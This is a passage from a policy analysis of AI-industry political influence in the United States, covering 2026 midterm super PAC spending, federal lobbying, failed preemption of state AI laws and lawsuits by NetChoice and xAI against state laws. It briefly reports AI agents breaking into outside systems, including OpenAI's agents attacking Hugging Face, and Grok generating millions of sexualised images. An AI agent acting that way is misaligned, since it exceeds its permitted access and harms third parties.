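| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future for Ashley Hinson (R) | $171,000 | Lost |
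| Kansas, Senate | AI groups for Roger Marshall (R) | $81,000 | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | You Can Push Back for Manny Rutinel (D), primary | $977,000 | Won |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Guardrails Alliance against Buckhout | $612,000 | Won |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (R), primary | $263,000 | Won |

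The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that promotes AI. The Guardrails Alliance and You Can Push Back both want more regulation, although a crypto billionaire funds You Can Push Back. In total, the AI groups spent about $7.6 million on campaigns that lost and $2.5 million on campaigns that won. Leading the Future's side lost both of its races in the table, while Public First won two of its three. Stan puts the South Carolina spending higher, at $4.8 million. The Democratic winner there, Annie Andrews, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline".

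These losses do not prove that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Yglesias (2026) notes in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* that Democrats did a little over four points better nationally than public information had suggested. Most of the AI money in these races supported Republicans, who would have struggled anyway. In Kansas, AI groups spent only $81,000 on the losing Republican's side, which is too little to have caused much of a backlash. However, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day.

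Leading the Future spent about $10 million on that autumn's general election, mainly on safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him the groups had realised how unpopular the industry had become.

### Why a high win rate can mislead

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman said that its network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, grouped the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Her totals differ slightly from Fairshake's but give a similar overall success rate of 91% (84 of 92).

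A group could achieve nearly as much without changing a single result. Suppose that favourites win 98% of the time and that competitive races are even. A donor whose money had no effect would then expect to pick

74 × 0.98 + 18 × 0.50 ≈ 81.5 winners,

or 89% of the 92 races. Fairshake did better by two or three races, which could easily be luck. Measured by money instead of races, its record looks much worse, because about half of the $154.5 million it spent had supported losers.

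The same caution applies to a low win rate. A group that spends the most where its candidate is in trouble will lose often, even if its ads help. Crypto money may have narrowed Brown's victory, but a count of wins and losses would not show it.

Crypto groups also did better in primaries. They spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of that, or 64%, backed winners. Advertising may matter more in primaries because fewer people vote and voters can't rely on party labels. The donors may also have been good at spotting likely winners.

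White describes the small contributions to safe candidates as a way to buy or reward loyalty and to improve the donors' win rate. These contributions can help the industry without affecting who wins, because a member of Congress who was certain to be re-elected may still be grateful and more willing to take a donor's call.

### Can election money work through fear?

A super PAC might influence many politicians by attacking only a few. Suppose 100 legislators are considering a bill that a super PAC opposes, and it can afford to spend $8 million against five of them. Each then faces a 5% chance of a very expensive campaign. Someone who cares only mildly about the bill may decide supporting it isn't worth the risk, and if enough legislators do, the super PAC can stop the bill before spending anything. The crypto executive Brian Armstrong encouraged this kind of calculation in 2024 when he boasted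 that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

The stablecoin law is the usual evidence that election spending works, but other factors may also explain why it passed. The 2024 elections gave Republicans control of Congress and returned Donald Trump, who had promised to help the crypto industry, to the presidency. Some members who voted for the law had probably supported it all along.

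Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act is a more direct example. She proposed it in the same week as the first ad against Bores, many months before his primary, and Lapowsky thought the ad's early timing suggested that Leading the Future might also have been targeting Hochul. An anonymous source who had seen her changes said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Leading the Future later funded a committee supporting a candidate for governor of Florida, so it was willing to spend on governors as well as members of Congress. But one person's gut reaction is weak evidence, and the fundraisers, Trump's opposition to state AI laws and Hochul's earlier doubts would also have encouraged her to make the changes.

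Other politicians were less easily deterred. Lasher campaigned on AI safety in the same race in which Leading the Future was making an example of Bores. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia refused to give up on AI regulation, criticised AI super PACs in his campaign and won his race for the state Senate. In July 2026 Hochul herself ordered a year-long halt to the construction of large data centres, and in September she appeared with Bores to promote the RAISE Act. By then the public was angrier about AI, which may have made defying the industry seem safer than it had the previous December.

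Comparing politicians who face different levels of electoral risk would provide better evidence. If fear of industry spending matters, those about to retire should support AI regulation more often than colleagues with similar views who face a difficult primary. Members should also change position soon after a super PAC threatens them, with no new argument or amendment to explain it. Private messages between legislators and their staff could show whether they discussed the threat, and interviews might uncover bills that nobody dared to introduce, which wouldn't appear in voting records.

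The 2026 results provide another test. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If fear of the super PACs was holding legislators back, those in office before the election should now be more willing to support regulation. Researchers would have to allow for the shift in public opinion, perhaps by comparing members the super PACs had threatened with similar members they had left alone.

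## Congress: the 2022 platform bill and the attempt to override state AI laws

Leading the Future and its donors want one set of national AI rules to replace the states' laws, and only Congress can enact it. Large technology companies have fought two major battles in Congress since 2021, with plenty of money for both. In the first, they opposed a competition bill aimed at the biggest online platforms, and it died without a floor vote. In the second, most of them wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, and Congress refused.

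### The American Innovation and Choice Online Act

In its antitrust suits, the government has to prove that a company holds a monopoly in a particular market, which took years against Google and failed against Meta. In October 2021 Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, proposed the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have barred the largest platforms from a list of practices without requiring proof of a monopoly. Its main targets were Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta.

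The bill would have barred covered platforms from favouring their own products over those of businesses that relied on them, if doing so would materially harm competition. Amazon, for example, could not have put its own brand of batteries at the top of its search results merely because it owned the brand. It also could not have used other sellers' private sales data to design a competing product. A company could have defended a banned practice by proving that it needed the practice to protect safety, privacy or security.

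The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 20 January 2022 by 16 votes to 6. All 11 Democrats and five of the 11 Republicans supported it, although several of them said they wanted changes before a final vote. Smaller technology companies such as Yelp and DuckDuckGo backed the bill, and the Justice Department endorsed it that March.

The four companies and their trade groups campaigned hard against it, warning in advertisements that it would end free shipping on Amazon Prime. The sponsors denied this. In June 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported, using data from the tracking firm AdImpact, that opponents had spent about $36 million on television and internet advertising since the start of 2021. Supporters had spent a tiny fraction of that. In September Bloomberg estimated that the four companies and their trade groups had spent almost $95 million on lobbying over roughly the same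 period. That figure covers all their lobbying, including on taxes and immigration, so it greatly overstates what they spent on this bill.

### Why the platform bill never got a vote

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, decided which bills reached the Senate floor. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote by prolonging debate. Democrats held 50 seats, so even a united party would have needed ten Republicans. Klobuchar and Grassley insisted they had the votes, while Schumer reportedly told donors they did not.

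The bill's supporters also disagreed about how it should affect content moderation. Some Republicans hoped its ban on discriminating between businesses would stop platforms from removing conservative apps and publishers. In June 2022 four Democratic senators, led by Brian Schatz, asked Klobuchar to amend the bill because they feared it would stop platforms from removing hate speech and disinformation. If she had agreed, she could have lost Republican votes.

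The timing was also poor, because some Democrats in close races did not want to vote on a divisive bill just before the November 2022 elections. Republicans then won the House, where their leaders opposed the bill, and it lapsed at the end of the year. Congress did pass two modest antitrust measures that December. One raised the fees for reviewing large mergers, and the other made it easier for states to keep their antitrust suits in their chosen courts.

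The advertising may well have increased some Democrats' unease. But the bill could have failed without it, because it needed ten Republican votes and its backers disagreed about one of its main effects. Because Schumer never held a vote, senators didn't have to take a recorded position, and nobody can check whether the campaign changed any minds. Congress has also repeatedly failed to pass a general privacy law. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) attributes this to disagreements over legal liability and how far a federal law should override state laws, despite support in both parties for some kind of law.

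### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote. One clause would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, explains that this moratorium differed from ordinary preemption because it would have paused the states' authority without requiring a federal standard to replace their laws.

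Republicans put the clause in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. Every provision in these bills must have a real effect on the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money. Opponents included 17 Republican governors and a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general. Musicians also objected, particularly in Tennessee, which had a new law against using AI to imitate a singer's voice.

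Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed on a five-year version with exceptions. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and proposed deleting the clause. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it on 1 July 2025. The vote would have been much closer a few days earlier, but even Cruz voted for deletion once he knew he had lost.

The technology companies were divided. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft wanted some federal limit on state AI laws. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium and called ten years far too long for a technology changing so fast. According to S&P Global (2025), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for large technology companies, later argued that overriding state rules would cut procurement costs and raise tax revenue.

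A better argument for federal rules is that developers shouldn't have to satisfy 50 different laws. Even Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, agreed in Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025) that a patchwork would be a poor long-term result, but he thought states should act as long as Congress did not. The state laws were also less burdensome than critics implied. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that states had mostly shown restraint because they wanted to attract investment.

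### A second defeat and an executive order

In November 2025 Trump called for "one Federal Standard", and Republican leaders in the House tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Fortune's *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (2025) reported that some leading Republicans objected. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, gave up in early December. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that both attempts had failed because their sponsors wanted to remove state rules without offering a meaningful federal standard.

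Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome, and asked officials to draft a preemption bill for Congress. Rob Bonta, California's Democratic attorney general, and Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, both objected. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal step towards preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

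Even without a new statute, the order and the threat of preemption may have discouraged local legislatures from regulating AI. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* describes a "cooling effect" on them, though New York finished its RAISE Act three months after the order.

### The bills of 2026

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike the moratorium, it combined limits on state AI laws with federal rules. The 269-page draft would have required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks covering much the same risks as California's SB 53. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of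 state laws* (2026). It would also have required an audit every six months, which California's legislators had removed from their own law.

The proposal would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at how companies develop AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use AI. According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the federal rules.

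House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it. Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours stronger AI rules, complained that the draft would turn the states' minimum standards into a federal maximum. His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose preemption. The draft addressed the main objection to the moratorium, and arguably protected the public better against catastrophic risks than California did. But critics still didn't trust Congress to update the rules once states had lost the power to do so.

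By September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, more members of Congress were willing to regulate, but Congress still didn't pass anything. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The White House preferred voluntary commitments and signed an accord with the largest companies.

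Rijo (2026) noted in *Democrats win Congress* that the Democratic victory in November ended the chances of the Republicans' preferred version of preemption. No federal law overriding state AI laws had passed by early December. Any bill still pending when the new Congress takes office in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A different kind of preemption remains possible. After the defence bill fight, several senior Democrats told Courier Newsroom that they would make a national AI standard a priority if they won the House.

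### What lobbying reports count

Companies that lobby the federal government must report roughly how much they spend on it each quarter. As in California, they don't have to say how much went to each bill or subject they list.

The lobbying reports leave out advertising, public relations, campaign donations, lobbying of state governments, and advice from people who do not meet the legal definition of a lobbyist. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reported that TurbineOne, a defence AI company, pays the lobbying firm Forbes Tate for help with its message on AI. The fees remain private because Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for the company. Election spending can be much larger than lobbying spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives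 and investors to super PACs and groups that hide their donors.

Adding up lobbying reports can count the same money twice, because a company's own report should include what it paid outside firms, and those firms also report the fees. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* avoids this by taking the larger of the two figures for each organisation. It puts all federal lobbying in 2025 at $5.33 billion.

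Bloomberg Government calculated that outside lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work that year. The figure is a rough measure of interest in AI, not of spending by AI companies, because it counts fees from any report that mentions terms such as robotics, self-driving cars or the "internet of things", even when the fee also covered other work. It also excludes in-house lobbyists, so it is not comparable with the company totals below.

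| Company | 2025 | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $6.0 million | $5.9 million |
| Amazon | $17.9 million | $4.4 million | Less than Meta |
| Google | $13.1 million | $3.6 million | Less than Meta |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | $2.7 million | Less than Meta |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.3 million | $7.5 million for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together |
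| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $2.0 million | Included in the $7.5 million |
| OpenAI | About $3 million | $1.2 million | Included in the $7.5 million |

Most of the 2025 totals come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which found that Meta spent more than any other company in any industry. Meta still accounted for only about 0.5% of all federal lobbying. Most of the spring figures come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), while *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* gives Amazon's. Meta's autumn figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives a higher spring total for Google, $5.3 million, perhaps because it included more of the company's filings.

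The combined figure for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI comes from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. In October 2026, POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reported that the three had spent 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The spring figures for the three companies add up to about $4.4 million, which would make the quarterly increase 70%, so POGO's method must differ from the one behind the spring column. POGO's comparison is safer because it presumably counted both quarters the same way.

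Smaller AI companies' lobbying spending is growing fast from a low base. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and $1.6 million a year later, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together paid for 324 lobbyists in spring 2026, by Issue One's count, or about three for every five members of Congress.

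### Companies that want different things

These totals include lobbying for purposes other than opposing AI regulation. Meta's lobbyists worked on child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI. According to Issue One, Meta also tried to add legal immunity for the industry to a child safety bill. Anthropic increased its spending while it was fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models and the Commerce Department was restricting their export. Much of its lobbying was therefore about how the government was treating the company.

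Some of the companies' aims conflict. Anthropic has called for strict limits on selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia wants to sell them there. OpenAI and the music industry lobbied on opposite sides of a copyright dispute. The Recording Industry Association of America paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and ASCAP, which collects royalties for songwriters, paid them more than Anthropic or Apple did. Bloomberg Government's $130 million figure includes spending by both sides of that dispute.

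Companies' lobbying positions also change. In 2025, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws. By September 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said it was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements. He also promised to support state laws that strengthened AI safety, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The Tech Oversight Project's *$653 Million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists* lists OpenAI among the companies pushing for "blanket AI preemption". The two positions could be compatible, since a company can want strict federal rules and still oppose state regulation.

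### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei went further than other chief executives, calling on the industry in September 2026 to slow its development of more capable models and promising outside evaluators access inside Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and said he would match the commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei outlined a law for frontier developers that would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators based inside the companies. It would let the government block risky training runs and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

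David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. He had accused Anthropic of the same thing a year earlier. The charge fits Stigler's theory and Peltzman's point that large firms bear the costs of rules more easily. If audits and evaluators cost every developer $10 million a year, a company with sales of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a startup with sales of $100 million would spend 10%. Established companies also employ most of the specialists who would help write the tests, so they could steer the standards towards methods they already use.

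A law that required a slowdown could also protect the leading companies. Lau and colleagues report that paying customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. Such a law would give the companies a much stronger defence. They could also all spend less on racing one another without fearing that a rival would get ahead.

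Supporters of such rules have good answers to some of these objections. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 can exempt the startup altogether. The waiting period would apply first to whichever company had the strongest model, giving competitors time to catch up. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, though they should have wanted it if strict rules were an obvious way to shut out rivals. Some of the bill's supporters, such as Hinton and Bengio, did not own a frontier developer that stood to gain.

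Amodei's plan might still be bad for competition, because a rule can reduce a real danger and also help the company that proposed it. The details matter more than his motives, particularly who sets the tests, whether small developers are exempt and whether a challenger can appeal if the government blocks its training run. Sacks's objection is most convincing against the power to block training, because an official who relied on the leading companies for advice could block a newcomer without realising the advice was biased.

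Critics on the left worry about a different kind of capture. AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* argues that a weak federal law written by industry would work like a moratorium by stopping states from passing anything stronger. Sacks's charge would be stronger if large developers supported expensive duties and opposed exemptions for small developers, while AI Now's would be stronger if large developers supported preemption but resisted audits and penalties.

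### Why money did not buy the moratorium

Companies that want a bill to fail have an easier task than companies that want one to pass. A controversial bill usually has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber and then avoid a veto. As a rough illustration, suppose it has a 70% chance at each of these five stages, and that the stages are independent. Its chance of becoming law is

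0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 17%.

Lobbyists who guaranteed success at one stage would raise the bill's overall chance of passing only to 24%, while lobbyists who cut the chance at one stage to 10% would reduce the overall chance to about 2%. Opponents can concentrate on the stage where the bill is weakest, but supporters need to win at every stage. Most bills fail even when nobody spends money against them, so a company that opposes a bill will often appear more powerful than it is.

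The platform bill and the moratorium fit this pattern. The companies needed only to keep the platform bill off the Senate floor in 2022, but they needed a majority to pass the moratorium in 2025, and they failed twice. Republican senators were able to stop the two AI safety bills in September 2026 just by objecting, because fast-tracking a bill in the Senate requires every senator's consent.

Olson expected an industry to lose some of its advantage on issues that also mobilise other organised groups. The moratorium threatened governors, state prosecutors, musicians and child safety campaigners, many of whom had influence with Republicans that the technology companies could not match. The companies also offered voters nothing in return, and one of the leading AI developers was arguing against them. More lobbying might have won over a few senators, but it would not have made the governors more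 willing to give up their powers.

Companies that oppose regulation will again have the easier task in the new Congress. Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the day after the election, that Democrats might hold as many as 261 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Even with those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Londono (2026) sees the veto as a reason to write a light-touch law that Trump might sign, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Democrats who want a strict law will probably have to offer Republicans something they value, most obviously limits on state AI laws.

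## Lawsuits against state technology and AI laws

Congress has not overridden state AI laws, so companies that object to one have to fight it in court. They usually sue before the law takes effect and ask for an injunction, which can block the law for years.

### How a company blocks a law

A company challenging a state law sues the official who would enforce it, usually the state's attorney general. The company must first show that it has standing, meaning that the law is injuring it or is about to, and that a ruling could prevent the injury. A trade association can sue on behalf of its members if at least one of them has standing. When Elon Musk's social network X challenged a Minnesota law on election "deepfakes", AI-made imitations of real people, a judge denied it an early ruling because it had not shown that the law could harm it, as Weld (2025) reported in *Judge Rejects X's Early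 Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*.

Companies that challenge a state law argue that it conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Most cases rely on the First Amendment, which protects speech. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the state normally has to prove that the law serves a compelling purpose and restricts no more speech than necessary. Few laws pass this test, called strict scrutiny. Laws that burden speech only incidentally face intermediate scrutiny, which is much easier to pass, so the choice of test often decides the case.

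Companies also challenge state laws under the commerce clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts infer from it that a state may not discriminate against businesses elsewhere or burden interstate trade excessively. AI developers can argue that a state is in effect regulating models built outside its borders. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law regulating pork, most of which came from farms in other states.

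Because a full case takes too long, the company asks for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the court decides the case. The judge considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it would face irreparable harm without the order, which side would suffer more from losing at this stage, and what serves the public interest. Irreparable harm is damage that a later payment could not undo, such as the publication of a trade secret. Either side can immediately appeal the ruling on the injunction.

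### NetChoice's record

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, YouTube, Snapchat, Reddit and X, has sued more states over online safety laws than anyone else. Nearly 20 states have passed certain child privacy and safety laws since 2022, and Bloomberg Law's *Child Online Safety Laws* (2026) calls NetChoice the main driver of litigation against them. NetChoice opened a litigation centre in 2023 and won an order against California's design code for children's online services that September, according to Bloomberg Government's *Online Age-Check State Laws Run Into Constitutional Headwinds*. NetChoice (2025) reports filing 10 new cases and winning four permanent injunctions in 2025.

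NetChoice can afford excellent lawyers. Paul Clement, a former US Solicitor General, argued its 2024 case at the Supreme Court. It has also hired Davis Wright Tremaine, a large media law firm, and Lehotsky Keller Cohn, co-founded by a former solicitor general of Texas. Members share the cost, and the lawyers can reuse their research from one state to the next, as Galanter would expect of a repeat player.

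| State | Law | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | Age checks on social media | Permanently blocked |
| Virginia | Daily time limits for minors | Blocked while the case continues |
| Colorado | Warnings on social media | Blocked in November 2025 while the case continues |
| Arkansas | Second version of its age-check law | Blocked in April 2026 while the case continues |
| Texas | Central content rule of its child safety law, HB 18 | Block upheld on appeal |
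| California | Design code for children's services | State partly won on appeal in March 2026 |
| Tennessee | Parental consent for under-18s | NetChoice won another chance to seek an injunction |
| Ohio | Parental consent for minors | State won on appeal, but the law is on hold |
| Georgia | Age checks, and parental consent for under-16s | State won on appeal in October 2026 |
| New York | Warning labels on websites | NetChoice sued in November 2026 |

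NetChoice also challenges state taxes. Its *Litigation Center* reports that Maryland's tax court struck down the state's tax on digital advertising and that NetChoice has sued Illinois over two new taxes.

NetChoice's biggest case was *Moody v. NetChoice*, about Texas and Florida laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. NetChoice describes the Supreme Court's July 2024 ruling as a victory, but the result was mixed. The justices said the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about which posts to include in its main feed. They also threw out both appeals court rulings, including one in NetChoice's favour, because the lower courts had looked only at the laws' most obvious uses.

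NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a whole law rather than one application of it. After *Moody*, a plaintiff in such a case has to show that a law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. NetChoice failed to do this in Georgia, where the federal appeals court complained that it had not even supplied a full list of its members that the law covered, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). Georgia was able to defend itself with five lawyers from the attorney general's office, and NetChoice lost for lack of evidence that it could have collected from its members. In the longer run, though, the heavier burden of proof may favour rich plaintiffs, since a small group could not easily survey everything a law covers.

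States won a more important victory in June 2025, when the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* and upheld a Texas law requiring pornography websites to check visitors' ages. A year later, the federal Sixth Circuit appeals court upheld Ohio's social media law. In a post collected in Masnick and Gellis's *Netchoice stories*, Mike Masnick, a critic of such laws, writes that the Ohio ruling was predictable after the Texas one. He says most internet companies had stayed out of the Texas case because they did not want to defend pornography. If so, some very experienced litigants let an adult industry trade group fight a case that set a precedent that later hurt them.

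In July 2026 the Supreme Court let Texas enforce a law requiring parental consent before minors download apps, according to *Supreme Court Lets Texas Enforce Law* (Cortright, 2026).

NetChoice can delay a law even when it loses in court. Ohio's law was due to take effect in January 2024. The state won its appeal in June 2026, but the same appeals court agreed to keep the law on hold while NetChoice asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. NetChoice was still preparing its petition in October, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026). NetChoice has delayed the law for almost three years, much as the technology companies in Ireland have postponed paying their fines.

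A state that loses may also have to pay the other side's lawyers, because federal civil rights law lets judges award legal fees to plaintiffs who win constitutional claims. Judges make these awards case by case, so the total that states have paid NetChoice is hard to establish. In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff cannot recover fees if it wins only a preliminary injunction before the case becomes moot. A state that expects to lose can therefore avoid paying fees by repealing its law before final judgment.

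### xAI against California, Colorado and Minnesota

Musk's AI company, xAI, has challenged AI laws in three states. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train publicly available generative AI. In its December 2025 complaint, xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argued that the law was vague, violated its right to free speech and took its property without compensation.

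Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction in March 2026. He thought the company had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an injunction requires a likelihood. He criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law reported in *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The lack of specifics was surprising because xAI knows exactly what data it used, though giving details might have revealed the secrets it wanted to protect.

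xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In a brief described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute, a free speech group at Columbia University, argues that transparency laws can break the hold large developers have over information about their systems. The appeal could also affect the safety disclosures that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, so it should be easier to defend against the property claim than against the speech claim.

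In Colorado, xAI got further without winning a ruling. The state's 2024 AI Act required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and education. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, claiming that the law violated free speech and equal protection, burdened interstate commerce and was too vague (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). Within weeks, the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce it. The court's order covered any violation up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, as well as any replacement law passed in the same session (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

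Colorado passed that replacement in May. Companies must still tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, and must explain unfavourable results. People can ask for a human review. But the new law drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. It takes effect in January 2027. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that in October 2026 enforcement was still suspended and xAI's suit was continuing. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups were also asking Weiser to revise his draft rules.

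In May 2026 Minnesota banned AI tools that "nudify" people by turning ordinary pictures of them into sexual images, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Legislators voted 197 to 1 for the ban. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricted too much lawful expression. The company's Grok chatbot had produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

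Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban at xAI's request, first in an emergency ruling and then on 4 September. He reasoned that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment, and xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that xAI had changed Grok in Minnesota before the September ruling.

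xAI sued both states within four months, but Minnesota defended its law while Colorado agreed to a pause. A difference in the company's resources cannot explain this. Minnesota's law was easier to defend in public and had almost unanimous support, while Weiser and Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had expressed doubts about their state's law before xAI sued.

### The Justice Department joins in

The federal government helped xAI in both cases. Trump's executive order had called for an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. The Department of Justice created it in a January memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), and instructed it to argue that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful. The task force includes representatives of the Solicitor General's office, which handles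 the government's Supreme Court cases.

The department joined xAI's Colorado suit on 24 April. It argued that the state was forcing developers to discriminate by making them responsible for unequal results between groups, and that an exception for efforts to increase diversity also permitted discrimination. It did not use the commerce clause. Cooper and colleagues note that the department's announcement did not mention the task force, though they think Trump's order could well have led to the intervention. The Commerce Department had missed a March deadline to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.

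In August the Justice Department filed a brief supporting xAI against Minnesota over the state's "nudify" ban. The department objected that the ban could cover an AI image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, and warned that excessive state measures could harm national security, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The judge still ruled for Minnesota.

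The task force puts federal lawyers on the industry's side, which makes it harder to describe these cases as rich companies against poor governments. The task force does not seem to have won a ruling against a state AI law so far. In November, the Justice Department created a separate task force to coordinate enforcement against misuse of AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

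### When the state sues first

States have done better when they accuse a company of breaking an older, general law. In March 2026, Meta lost a case that New Mexico's attorney general brought over harm to children. The same month, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a young woman's suit over the design of their products. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) links the two defeats to the industry's increased spending on political influence.

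A company cannot get an early injunction against a consumer protection law that has been in force for decades. It has to defend its own conduct, and the plaintiff can demand its internal documents. The plaintiffs in these cases also focused on how the products worked and what executives knew about them, which made it harder for the companies to win on the First Amendment alone. This supports Dickinson's argument that general law can already deal with many harms from new technology.

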